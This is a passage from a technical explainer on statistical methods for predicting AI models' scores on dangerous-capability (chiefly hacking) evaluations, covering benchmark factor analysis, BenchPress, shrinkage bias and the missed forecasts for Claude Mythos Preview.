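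Longer tasks extend the range of the data, but they also require a new estimate of how human time relates to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the roughly straight relationship on the existing tasks may not continue beyond 30 hours, and that it could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. If the longer tasks include open-ended ones, tasks that take people equally long could also differ more in how hard they are for an AI model, which would make human time a weaker basis for borrowing information.

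## Predicting a capability from other benchmarks

The time a task takes people roughly predicts how hard it will be for AI models, before any model has tried it. An AI model's scores on other benchmarks can likewise predict how well it will do on an evaluation it hasn't taken. Developers publish dozens of these scores with each release, so collecting them takes almost no work compared with writing another hacking task.

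An AI model's scores on some benchmarks can help predict its score on another because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. For example, a model that does well in competition mathematics is usually good at programming too. An evaluator can use this pattern to set a prior for the model's score on an expensive evaluation, then update it with the results of whatever tasks the model attempts.

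### From a table of scores to a prior

Suppose the published scores are in a table with one row for each AI model and one column for each benchmark. Factor analysis describes each score using a few numbers for the AI model, called latent factors because nobody measures them directly, and a matching set of numbers for the benchmark, called loadings. With two factors, the equation is

x = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + e.

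Here x is the AI model's score on the benchmark, converted to a logit and standardised so that each benchmark has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI model's factors are f₁ and f₂, the benchmark's loadings are g₁ and g₂, and e is the residual, the part of the score that the factors don't explain. For 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks, there are 434 factors and loadings in total, compared with 11,172 cells in the table.

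To build a prior from this equation, an evaluator can follow these steps:

1. Add the expensive evaluation to the table as another column, containing the results of the earlier AI models that took it, and standardise every column.
2. Start with random loadings. Find the factors that best fit the filled cells, then hold those factors fixed and find the best loadings, and repeat until the values settle. A small penalty on large values prevents extreme estimates for rows with few scores.
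3. Estimate the new AI model's factors from its known scores, multiply them by the loadings of the expensive evaluation, and convert the result back to a success rate.
4. For each earlier AI model that took the expensive evaluation, hide its result, refit, predict the result and record the error.
5. Average the squared errors and subtract the sampling variance. The square root of what remains is the residual spread, τ.

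The prediction then replaces the common mean in the shrinkage formula, where the own-data weight w is still τ²/(τ² + s²).

Suppose the benchmarks predict a success rate of 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and the AI model then solves 6 of 20, or 30%. At a rate of 40%, midway between the two, the sampling variance s² is 0.4 × 0.6 / 20 = 0.012. If τ is 10 percentage points, w is 0.45 and the estimate is 41%, with a standard error of 7.4 points. If τ is 20 points, w is 0.77 and the estimate is 35%, with a standard error of 9.6 points. The value of τ therefore determines whether the estimate is above or below a threshold of 40%.

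τ is hard to estimate when few AI models have taken the evaluation. Suppose eight models had taken it, and the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.022. Subtracting 0.012 leaves 0.010, and taking the square root gives an estimate for τ of 10 points. But the chi-square calculation used earlier for the five hacking domains gives a rough 95% range for τ of 0 to 26 points.

### What a prediction is worth in tasks

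If a prediction's errors have standard deviation τ, the prediction provides as much information as p(1−p)/τ² tasks, where p is the success rate and the AI model attempts each task once. Near a success rate of 40%, p(1−p) is 0.24, so a standard deviation of 10 percentage points is equivalent to 0.24/0.01, or 24 tasks, and one of 20 points is equivalent to 0.24/0.04, or 6 tasks. Near 5%, a standard deviation of 10 points would be equivalent to fewer than five tasks. The range of likely success rates would also extend below zero, so errors are better measured in logits when success rates are low.

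The size of τ depends on how strongly the known benchmarks correlate with the expensive evaluation, the target. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) predicts missing scores from these correlations. Let z be the AI model's standardised scores on the known benchmarks, R the matrix of correlations among those benchmarks, and c the vector of their correlations with the target. The predicted standardised target score is cᵀR⁻¹z, and the unexplained share of the target's variance is 1 − cᵀR⁻¹c. With a single known benchmark whose correlation with the target is r, these become rz and 1 − r².

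The table below applies the formula to an invented evaluation on which AI models' success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Correlation with the evaluation | Residual spread, in points | Worth in tasks near 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 17.3 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 14.3 | 12 |
| 0.866 | 10.0 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 6.2 | 62 |

If the other benchmarks don't correlate with the capability, the prediction is just the average result of earlier AI models, which is still as informative as results from six tasks. A correlation of 0.7 adds the equivalent of only six more tasks, because the gain depends on the square of the correlation.

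These correlations are uncertain. If five AI models have taken both evaluations and the observed correlation is 0.9, the usual 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.99. Smola warns that the accuracy calculated from poorly estimated correlations can overstate the accuracy on new AI models. The fourth step above therefore uses errors on hidden results instead of the formula for τ.

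### How many factors there are

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reviews several earlier studies which found that a few factors explain most of the variation in language models' scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 85% of the variance.

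Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used such factors for forecasting in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024). They derived a few capability measures from a fixed set of standard benchmarks, then fitted a separate formula to predict each harder target from those measures. In some tests, they fitted the formula to weaker AI models and predicted the results of stronger ones. Their method needs a nearly complete table of standard benchmark scores, and theirs was missing less than 5%.

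The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines an AI model's benchmark results into one number. It uses the two-parameter item response model from the previous section, with whole benchmarks in place of tasks. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together, so it can compare AI models that took different benchmarks as long as there is enough overlap. An evaluator could estimate the difficulty and discrimination of an expensive evaluation from earlier AI models' results, then use a new AI model's ability to predict its score on that evaluation. The index's unit and zero point are both arbitrary. GPT-5's index went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed the scale.

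Two AI models can be equally capable overall but have different strengths, which a single number can't capture. Greg Burnham examined these differences in *Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) using principal component analysis. This method finds factors in order of how much variance they explain. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Burnham reduced the scores to general capability plus a second factor related to the provider. The name "claudiness" refers to Anthropic's Claude models.

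If a provider's AI models share a pattern of strengths, predictions based only on general capability will tend to err in the same direction for all of them. An evaluator can check for this by averaging the residuals of the provider's earlier AI models on the expensive evaluation. If those AI models consistently scored 8 points below their predictions, the prediction for the next one should probably be lowered.

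The number of factors also depends on the benchmarks in the table. Smola counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance in each of three tables. Two were enough for 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Six were needed for 263 text-embedding models on 56 tasks, and eight for 118 AI models on 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards.

### BenchPress

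Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research built a predictor called BenchPress from public scores collected up to May 2026. Their table covers 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the cells. They kept only AI models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. They used one setting per AI model, because otherwise the scores from one setting would reveal those from another.

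They give two reasons for using two factors. First, when they hid some scores and predicted them, the error was lowest with two factors. This doesn't show that there are only two, because three-quarters of the cells are empty and there may be too little data to estimate a third factor well enough to improve predictions. Second, two factors explained more than 90% of the variance in the largest parts of the table with no missing scores. This is weaker evidence, because the first factor alone explained 78% to 90%, and these parts ranged from 42 AI models on 4 benchmarks to only 6 AI models on 13.

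The first factor represents general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The second separates long-context and coding benchmarks from competition mathematics and benchmarks where AI agents search the web. Four of the five AI models with the highest values on the second factor are Claude models, which fits Burnham's finding. However, all five models came out in 2024 or 2025, while two of the five benchmarks at the opposite end are mathematics competitions from 2026. The factor may therefore partly reflect which generation of benchmarks each model was tested on.

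BenchPress uses the two-factor equation above and includes the AI model's average standardised score, so it describes each AI model with three numbers. To test it, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each AI model's scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. Using each benchmark's average score as the prediction gave a median error of about 10 points, and adjusting that average for the AI model's overall standing reduced the error only to about 8.

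BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points on each of two independently compiled tables, and 4.4 points on an August 2026 update with 129 AI models and 253 benchmarks. When two AI models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time. Some of the error is probably unavoidable, because different testing software can shift an AI model's score on the same benchmark by more than five points.

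Zeng and Papailiopoulos also applied observational scaling laws to their table, using the eight most complete columns as the standard benchmarks. The median error was 5.9 points. They note that the method is better suited to predicting the performance of a stronger AI model when only weaker ones have been tested.

They then asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from the results of five similar AI models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it could see the names of the AI models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when it couldn't. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 remembered published results, but that wouldn't help with a new dangerous-capability evaluation.

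In a separate experiment, the researchers looked for a small set of benchmarks that could predict all the others. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which mostly test reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. Predictions from these five had a median error of 3.9 points. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the five using the same table and counted their known scores as predictions with zero error. An evaluator with one target would do better to choose the benchmarks that best predict it.

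### Predicting newly released AI models

Hiding scores at random is an easy test, because the table can include AI models released after the one being predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a stricter test on 27 AI models released between January and November 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to AI models released earlier, revealed 1, 5 or 10 of the newer model's scores, and predicted the rest. They repeated this with ten random choices of which scores to reveal.

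The table shows the median error in percentage points for the typical AI model and for three examples.

| Scores revealed | Median of 27 AI models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79 scores) | GPT-5 (67 scores) | Grok 3 Beta (21 scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

The fall to 2.6 points is misleading because these medians also count the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so revealing ten of them makes ten of its 21 errors zero. The median is then the smallest error on the 11 hidden scores.

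The zeros have much less effect on AI models with many scores. For the three models with more than 60 scores, the median error was 4.7 to 7.0 points with five scores revealed, and 4.2 to 5.7 with ten. These figures are a better guide to how accurate BenchPress would be for a new release.

### What made predictions unreliable

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible causes of prediction error. Benchmarks were harder to predict if AI models' scores on them varied widely, if few AI models had taken them, or if no other benchmark in the table correlated closely with them. AI models were harder to predict if they had few known scores, low scores or no close peer in the table. Predictions were also worse for AI models that didn't reason step by step before answering, and when all the other AI models in the table were much older.

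Removing all the benchmarks in the same category as the target made no detectable difference. Removing AI models from the same provider also had no statistically significant effect, but one of the two tests gave a p-value of 0.011, just above the researchers' cut-off of 0.01, so this is only weak evidence against a provider factor.

They trained small neural networks to estimate how reliable each prediction was, using these features and how much different prediction methods disagreed. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% of predictions with the highest estimated reliability.

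They also used these ratings to make prediction intervals. Each interval's width was the estimated risk of error times a multiplier, which was large enough that 90% of the other hidden scores fell inside their intervals. The 90% intervals were about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 40% would have an interval from about 27% to 54%. The 95% intervals were about 35 points wide, nearly as wide as the Wilson interval for 6 successes in 20 tasks.

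The 95% intervals show that large errors are more common than the median error suggests. If the errors followed a bell curve, a median error of 4.6 points would imply a standard deviation of 6.9 points. At a success rate near 40%, the prediction would then be as informative as results from about 51 tasks. The width of the 95% intervals implies a standard deviation of 9.0 points, which is equivalent to about 29 tasks. A bell-curve prior based on the median error would therefore be too narrow.

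Another experiment is especially relevant to new evaluations, which few AI models have taken. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores each and varied how many of those scores BenchPress could use. The last column below converts the interval widths into numbers of tasks, again assuming a bell curve and a success rate near 40%.

| AI models with a known score on the benchmark | Median error, in points | Median width of 80% interval | Worth in tasks |
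|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 32.3 | 15 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.3 | 25 |
| 15 | 4.9 | 23.3 | 29 |
| 20 | 4.7 | 23.0 | 30 |

Testing ten earlier AI models instead of five makes the prediction much more useful, but going from 15 to 20 adds little.

### AI models stronger than the earlier ones

Safety evaluators are often most concerned about an AI model that is much more capable than its predecessors. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how well predictions work for such models. Their problem was easier in one respect, because they predicted a model's score on a whole benchmark after it had already answered 50 of the questions. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 AI models for each benchmark.

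The simplest method took the average score on 50 random questions and used no data from other AI models. The next simplest fit a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) to data from earlier AI models to predict the full score from the answers to 50 random questions. A third repeated this for 10,000 random sets of questions and kept the set that predicted best in cross-validation.

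In the first test, the researchers fitted the methods to a random 75% of the AI models and predicted the other 25%. In the second, they fitted them to the weakest half and predicted the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points for these three methods and two others.

| Method | Similar AI models | Stronger AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
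| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Item response model combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Prediction corrected by the AI model's own answers | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The simple regression reduced the error by more than a third when the AI models were similar, and most of the elaborate methods did no better. But when the new AI models were stronger, the regression's error was 13.6 points, almost three times that of the plain average. The plain average would have about the same error with only six questions, so relying on weaker AI models wasted most of the information in the 50 answers.

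More questions didn't solve this problem. With 200 questions, the plain average's error fell to 2.0 points, but the regression's was still 11.1. The relationship between the sampled answers and the full score was different for strong AI models than for the weak ones used for fitting. The ridge penalty may have increased the regression's error, because it pulls predictions towards the weak models' average.

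For stronger AI models, only the last method in the table, an estimator that stays valid when the prediction is wrong, beat the plain average. It did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but reduced the error by only 13% on average. Zhang and colleagues also report that the plain average beats every method if it uses twice as many questions, even among similar AI models. Their average errors don't support this, since the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions, compared with 2.7 for the best regression with 50.

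These results seem to conflict with the BenchPress test on new releases, many of which were also stronger than most earlier AI models. This is probably because BenchPress could use every AI model released by then, including some of similar capability, while Zhang and colleagues used only the weakest half and left a gap between those AI models and the ones they predicted. Similarly, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of their AI models less accurately from the oldest third than from the middle third. Predictions may therefore work for an ordinary release but fail for a large jump in capability.

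### Using the answers as well as the scores

Most of these methods use only whether an AI model was right or how well it scored. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that also uses the content of the model's saved answers. It converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It treats two models as similar if they gave similar answers to similar questions, even if they never received the same question. It then predicts a model's missing benchmark score by averaging the scores of the five most similar models that took the benchmark.

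Helm and colleagues compared this with completing the table from scores alone, as BenchPress does. They used two collections of results, with 18 tasks from the HELM leaderboard and 16 from a database called Every Eval Ever. A "task" here is a set of questions, such as those on a mathematics subject. They hid about half of the scores and, when predicting an AI model's scores, excluded all other AI models from the same developer. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

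| Collection and number of AI models | Scores alone | Answers | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 10 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| HELM, 93 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| Every Eval Ever, 10 | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Every Eval Ever, 45 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |

Using the answers helped most when there were few AI models to learn from, as is usual in dangerous-capability testing. With all 93 AI models in the HELM collection, the combined method's advantage was not statistically significant.

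The average errors are larger than the BenchPress median of 4.6 points, partly because an average gives more weight to large misses and partly because excluding the developer's other AI models removes some of the closest peers. If the errors follow a bell curve and the success rate is near 40%, a prediction with an average error of 10.5 points is about as precise as testing the model on 14 tasks. A prediction with an average error of 13.9 points is about as precise as testing it on 8.

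The researchers also tested the case where the AI model has answered a few questions from the benchmark itself. With eight questions from each HELM task, the AI model's own average had an error of 9.2 points and the answer-based prediction 10.9. A weighted average of the two had an error of 7.3.

In these experiments, the missing results were chosen at random. Helm and colleagues point out that in practice, whether an AI model is tested on a benchmark depends on its developer, its release date and how well people expect it to do. Dangerous-capability evaluations are an example, because evaluators have more reason to test an AI model they already suspect is capable.

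### How far this carries over to dangerous capabilities

Published tests of these methods mostly use general benchmarks, so there is little direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. The BenchPress table includes CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. CyberGym is one of the five benchmarks at the far end of the second factor, so predictions from general capability alone would probably be less accurate for it than for most benchmarks. A suite of safety tests was the hardest benchmark in the table to predict from any single other benchmark. Its highest correlation with another benchmark was 0.62, while the median across benchmarks was 0.97. Safety behaviour probably depends more on how a developer trains its AI models than on how capable they are.

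Dangerous-capability evaluations also tend to have the features that made BenchPress unreliable. Few AI models have scores on them, and there may be no public benchmark whose scores correlate closely with theirs. Hacking is probably easier to predict than laboratory biology, because many public benchmarks test programming and the use of software tools. The biology trial described earlier couldn't be added to the table as a column, because its participants could use several AI models at once and it produced no separate score for each model.

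The BenchPress and HELM results suggest that for an evaluation run on only five to ten AI models, a prediction from other benchmarks might be as informative as 8 to 25 additional tasks. Those results come from well-studied benchmarks, so the lower end seems a safer assumption until the evaluator has a record of prediction errors on the dangerous-capability evaluation itself. Even the equivalent of eight extra tasks would be useful in an evaluation with 20, as long as the prediction isn't systematically too high or too low.

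A deeper objection is that a common factor measures an AI model's tendency to score well on the benchmarks people have chosen to build and report, and this tendency need not be a capability. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and developers train their models on the kinds of problems benchmarks contain. Scores could rise together because developers work on all these skills at once, even if improving one skill doesn't improve another.

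A prediction can still be accurate in that case, since it only requires the correlation to continue. But if the correlation comes from developers' choices about training, it could break when those choices change. For example, a developer might improve its AI model's mathematics and programming while deliberately leaving out material on pathogens. The general factor and the predicted score on a biology evaluation would both rise, but the AI model's biology skills might not improve.

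The objection also applies to the size of differences on an index. Equal steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index represent equal gains in ability only if the logistic curve correctly describes how scores depend on ability. A curve with a different shape could fit the scores about as well and keep the AI models in nearly the same order, but change the distances between them. A higher index is therefore good reason to expect a higher score on a hacking evaluation, but it doesn't show how much higher. To estimate that, an evaluator needs hacking results from earlier AI models with similar index values, which don't exist when a new AI model is far ahead of the rest.

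## When borrowing misleads

If an AI model is unusual, borrowing from other domains, benchmarks or earlier AI models can move its estimate away from the truth. The shrinkage formula shows how large that error is and how unusual a group has to be before pooling makes its estimate less accurate.

### How far from the average is too far

Let d be the distance between a group's true success rate θ and the mean μ. The observed rate y equals θ on average, so the pooled estimate, μ + w(y − μ), averages μ + wd. The truth is μ + d, so the bias is

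−(1 − w)d.

In the five-domain hacking example, w is 0.66, so pooling moves each domain's estimate about a third of the way to the average of 45%. If a domain's true rate were 85%, its pooled estimate would average about 71%.

Pooling also reduces noise, because multiplying y − μ by w multiplies its variance by w². The expected squared error for this group is the squared bias plus the remaining variance:

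(1 − w)²d² + w²s².

The raw estimate has no bias and a variance of s². Pooling therefore has the smaller expected error when (1 − w)²d² is less than (1 − w²)s². Substituting τ²/(τ² + s²) for w turns this into

d² < 2τ² + s².

With τ² at 0.040 and s² at 0.0206, the limit is the square root of 0.101, or about 32 points from the average. Pooling helps a domain whose true rate is between roughly 13% and 77% and hurts one outside that range. If the true rates follow a bell curve with this τ, about one domain in nine is outside. Because results vary less when the true rate is high, using a domain's own sampling variance instead of the common s² lowers the upper limit to about 28 points above the average.

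Those are the domains that a danger evaluation is meant to find. Suppose an AI model needs stronger safeguards if its success rate in any domain is at least 75%, and the evaluator simply compares the estimate with that threshold. With 12 tasks, the raw estimate reaches 75% if the model solves nine, but the pooled estimate reaches it only if the model solves 11 (holding μ at 45% and w at 0.66).

| True success rate | Chance that the raw estimate reaches 75% | Chance that the pooled estimate does |
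|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 4% |
| 85% | 91% | 44% |
| 95% | nearly 100% | 88% |

Pooling almost eliminates the false alarms at 65%, but it misses more than half of the domains at 85%.

The pooled estimate can still be right on average. If the domains are exchangeable, the true rates of all the domains where an AI model solves 10 of 12 tasks will average about 70%, because luck produced some of those results. The bias formula instead describes the error for a domain whose true rate really is high. An evaluator who knows nothing else about the domain can't tell whether its score reflects luck or a high true rate, so 70% is a sensible estimate. The estimate becomes misleading when the evaluator has, or should have, other information about the domain.

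### A famous hitter and some small hospitals

Roberto Clemente, the batter whom Efron and Morris included in their baseball data because he was exceptional, turns out to sit almost exactly on the limit. The average player in the sample was hitting .265 after 45 at-bats. The sampling standard deviation was then about .066, and an own-data weight of 0.21 implies a τ of about .034, so the limit is about .082. Clemente hit .346 over the rest of the season, .081 above the average. As the formula predicts for someone at the limit, the two estimates did about equally badly: the pooled .290 was .056 too low and his early .400 was .054 too high. (Efron and Morris worked on a transformed scale, so these figures are approximate.)

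In baseball, an estimate that is too low is as bad as one that is too high. If Clemente had been an AI model and batting a dangerous skill, the low estimate would have been much worse than the high one. It was also avoidable, because the formula left out his earlier seasons. By 1970 he had won four batting titles, and nobody who followed the sport thought of him as exchangeable with the other 17 players.

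Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had a similar problem on a larger scale with its hospital ratings. It published death rates for each hospital on its Hospital Compare website, using a hierarchical model that shrank each hospital's rate towards the national mean. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined this model in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, using the records of about 208,000 heart-attack patients at some 3,600 hospitals. Hospitals that treat few heart attacks tend to have higher death rates, and the published ratings understated those rates.

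An invented example shows why. Suppose the national death rate is 15%, τ is 3 percentage points, and two hospitals each have a true rate of 20%. One has treated 1,000 patients, so w is 0.85 and its estimate will average about 19%. The other has treated 20, so w is 0.10 and its estimate will average 15.5%. The second hospital looks ordinary, and so does every other small hospital with the same problem. Shrinkage is strongest where data are scarcest, which is harmless if the amount of data is unrelated to the true rate, but here the two were related.

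In AI evaluations, too, the longest and most expensive tasks are the scarcest, and the newest models have the fewest published scores. If these models are also the most capable, and so matter most, shrinkage towards a common mean lowers their estimates the most.

No small hospital had enough patients for its data alone to show that its rating was wrong, but the errors all went in the same direction, so averaging over many small hospitals revealed them. An evaluator with results from several AI models can run the same check by sorting the groups by how much data each has, then comparing average predictions with average results.

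The remedy is to add a group-level predictor to the statistical model. When Silber and colleagues added each hospital's number of patients, the model's predictions improved significantly. A small hospital's estimate then shrinks towards the usual rate for small hospitals instead of the national mean. For AI models, the predictor could be the release date, the computing power used in training, or a score on a general capability index.

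But a predictor can only use features that other groups share. Data from earlier AI models can't show how much to add for the first model trained in some new way. A good predictor leaves fewer groups far from their predictions, but it also makes those groups harder to detect, because it reduces τ and so increases the weight on the prediction. If a predictor in the hacking example reduced τ from 20 points to 10, w would fall from 0.66 to 0.33 and the limit from 32 points to 20. The estimate for a domain 30 points above its prediction would then have a bias of 20 points. Without the predictor, the bias for a domain 30 points above the common mean was 10 points.

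### How a new AI model can break the assumptions

A new architecture or training method can raise an AI model's success rates in every domain at once. This breaks the assumption that the model's overall level is exchangeable with the levels of earlier AI models, or continues their trend. Estimates that borrow from those AI models will then be too low, as they were when Zhang and colleagues predicted the strongest AI models from the weakest. They will be too high for an AI model that falls below the trend, such as a small one made to be cheap. Neither problem affects pooling between an AI model's own domains, because μ then comes from that model's results.

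An evaluator will usually notice a change in success rate that is shared by all domains, because every task gives evidence of it. Suppose results from earlier AI models suggest that a new model will solve 45% of tasks in each of five domains, but its true rate is 65% in all of them. The evaluator gives it 12 tasks per domain and treats the total as a warning if a score at least that high would occur less than 5% of the time under the prediction. The warning threshold is then 34 of the 60 tasks, and the new model would solve at least that many about 93% of the time.

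A change in the capability profile is much harder to notice. Suppose the true rate is 65% in web attacks and 45% everywhere else, so the overall level is nearly ordinary. This violates the assumption that the AI model's strengths vary between domains about as much as those of other AI models, and in the same pattern. Pooling pulls the estimate for web attacks down towards the rest, which understates the danger there, and pulls the estimates for the weaker domains up slightly, which overstates the danger in them. Only the 12 web tasks can show the difference. A warning at nine solved tasks would catch it 35% of the time, but an evaluator who checks all five domains this way will get a false warning in at least one of them about 17% of the time. Raising the threshold to 10 tasks brings the false warnings back below 5% but lowers the chance of catching the real change to 15%. The shared strengths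 of Claude models, discussed in the previous section, are a mild example of such a profile.

Predictions from other benchmarks can also fail when the link between the benchmark and the dangerous capability changes. If a benchmark's questions leak into the training data, or a developer trains specifically for that kind of question, the score rises without a matching rise in ability, and the prediction for the dangerous capability is too high. In the previous section's example, a prediction of 50% led to a pooled estimate of 41%, just above a threshold of 40%. If contamination had added 10 points to that prediction, the right estimate would have been about 35%.

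If there are enough results from the AI model itself, they can reveal an inflated prediction, because the model will do worse than predicted. But if the hacking tasks themselves have leaked, those results are too high as well, and the only way to find out is to write new tasks and keep them private. The link can also weaken when a benchmark reaches its ceiling. Its scores stop rising while the capability continues to grow, so predictions based on it become too low.

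Finally, evaluators may have tested the AI models with different tools or amounts of effort. Pooling results across AI models relies on every result measuring the same thing. In the GPT-4 Turbo test that Barnett and Thiergart cite, better supporting software and several attempts at each flaw raised the success rate from 5% to 100%. Predictions for a new AI model are too low if the earlier ones had the weaker set-up. If the new model had it instead, its own results are too low, and shrinking them towards a higher prediction would reduce the error by accident.

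More tasks under the same set-up won't reveal this error, because a weak AI model and a poorly equipped one can get the same scores. The evaluator has to read the logs or rerun some tasks with better tools. It also helps to treat different set-ups as separate benchmarks. Epoch AI did this with one set of hacking challenges, because OpenAI had changed its set-up between o3 and GPT-5. Even an identical set-up can favour some AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent AI models gain more than older ones from a higher limit on tokens, the chunks of text that AI models read and write. A low limit therefore hides more of what recent models can do than of what older ones can.

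### The arrival of reasoning models

In late 2024, AI developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models are a natural test of exchangeability because developers trained them in a new way. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would involve fitting a hierarchical or item response model to earlier AI models' results, predicting the reasoning models' results on a set of hacking tasks, and comparing the predictions with the actual results.

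The trend in hacking ability gives indirect evidence. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. Someone who started from a correct estimate and assumed the slower rate would have been too low by a factor of 3.4 after two years. A forecaster at the start of 2024 would probably have done worse, because the 9.8-month figure includes the faster growth that followed.

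AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a similar revision. In November 2025 the institute put the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's software tasks over the same period.

These figures fit a change in the rate of progress better than a single jump. If the evaluator's prior starts from the latest AI model, using a doubling time of 9.8 months when the true one is 5.7 makes the prediction only about 14% too low after three months. If the prior comes from a line through all AI models since 2019, the error accumulates. Starting from the latest model protects against a change in the rate of progress, but not against a jump in the next release. It is also unclear from these figures how much of the acceleration came from reasoning,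 because developers were improving tools and using more computing power at the same time.

### What forecasts said about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. This model is a better test because AISI had estimated a trend two months before the announcement.

AISI's estimates use a suite of self-contained hacking tasks, the longest of which takes a human expert 12 hours. The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and measures the 80% time horizon. It estimates a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. At the February growth rate, that horizon would have reached about 40 minutes by April, or 28 minutes at the November rate. These forecasts are rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not lie exactly on the fitted curve.

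On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, always solved five of the six within the limit and always solved the sixth when the limit was removed. AISI reports that both models substantially exceeded both trends.

It is hard to say how far off the forecast was, because the two AI models had almost no failures from which to estimate the task length at which their success would fall off. Solving six out of six tasks also can't establish an 80% horizon of eight hours, because an AI model with a 61% success rate on a wider population of eight-hour tasks would still solve six randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time. But the forecast of a horizon under an hour was clearly wrong.

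AISI had tested how much its trend depended on any one AI model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check was reasonable, but it gave no warning because it showed only that the past AI models were consistent with one another. The forecast also depends on the next AI model being like them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates, in months, how far ahead of the trend two models were. It combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using a version of the item response model behind Epoch AI's general index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5). At AISI's February rate, 7 months corresponds to tasks about 2.8 times as long, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.8 times. This conversion is loose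 because the two scales measure different things.

Nobody could have made that comparison in March 2026. The best AI models scored near the maximum on most of the benchmarks available then. On one of them, Cybench, Mythos Preview solved every challenge in every trial. Much of its lead in Epoch AI's index comes from harder benchmarks released later, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. An evaluator who had predicted its abilities from the older benchmarks alone would have seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

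A benchmark's maximum achievable score can also be lower than 100%. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow the kind of attack the benchmark requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. For an AI model that succeeds on 60% of the vulnerabilities, this raises the logit from 0.4 to 2.5, a large difference in estimated ability.

Some of the confusion about Mythos Preview came from pooling results from different versions of it. Epoch AI separates an early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, from the stronger one that Anthropic released in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers an earlier version than the one AISI tested later. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the earlier version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus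 4.6. The later version finished in 6 of 10, and in 3 of 10 attempts it also finished a second simulation that no AI model had finished before. With ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between 3 and 6, but together with Epoch AI's index the results suggest a real improvement. An evaluator who used the early results as a prior for the released version would have set that prior too low.

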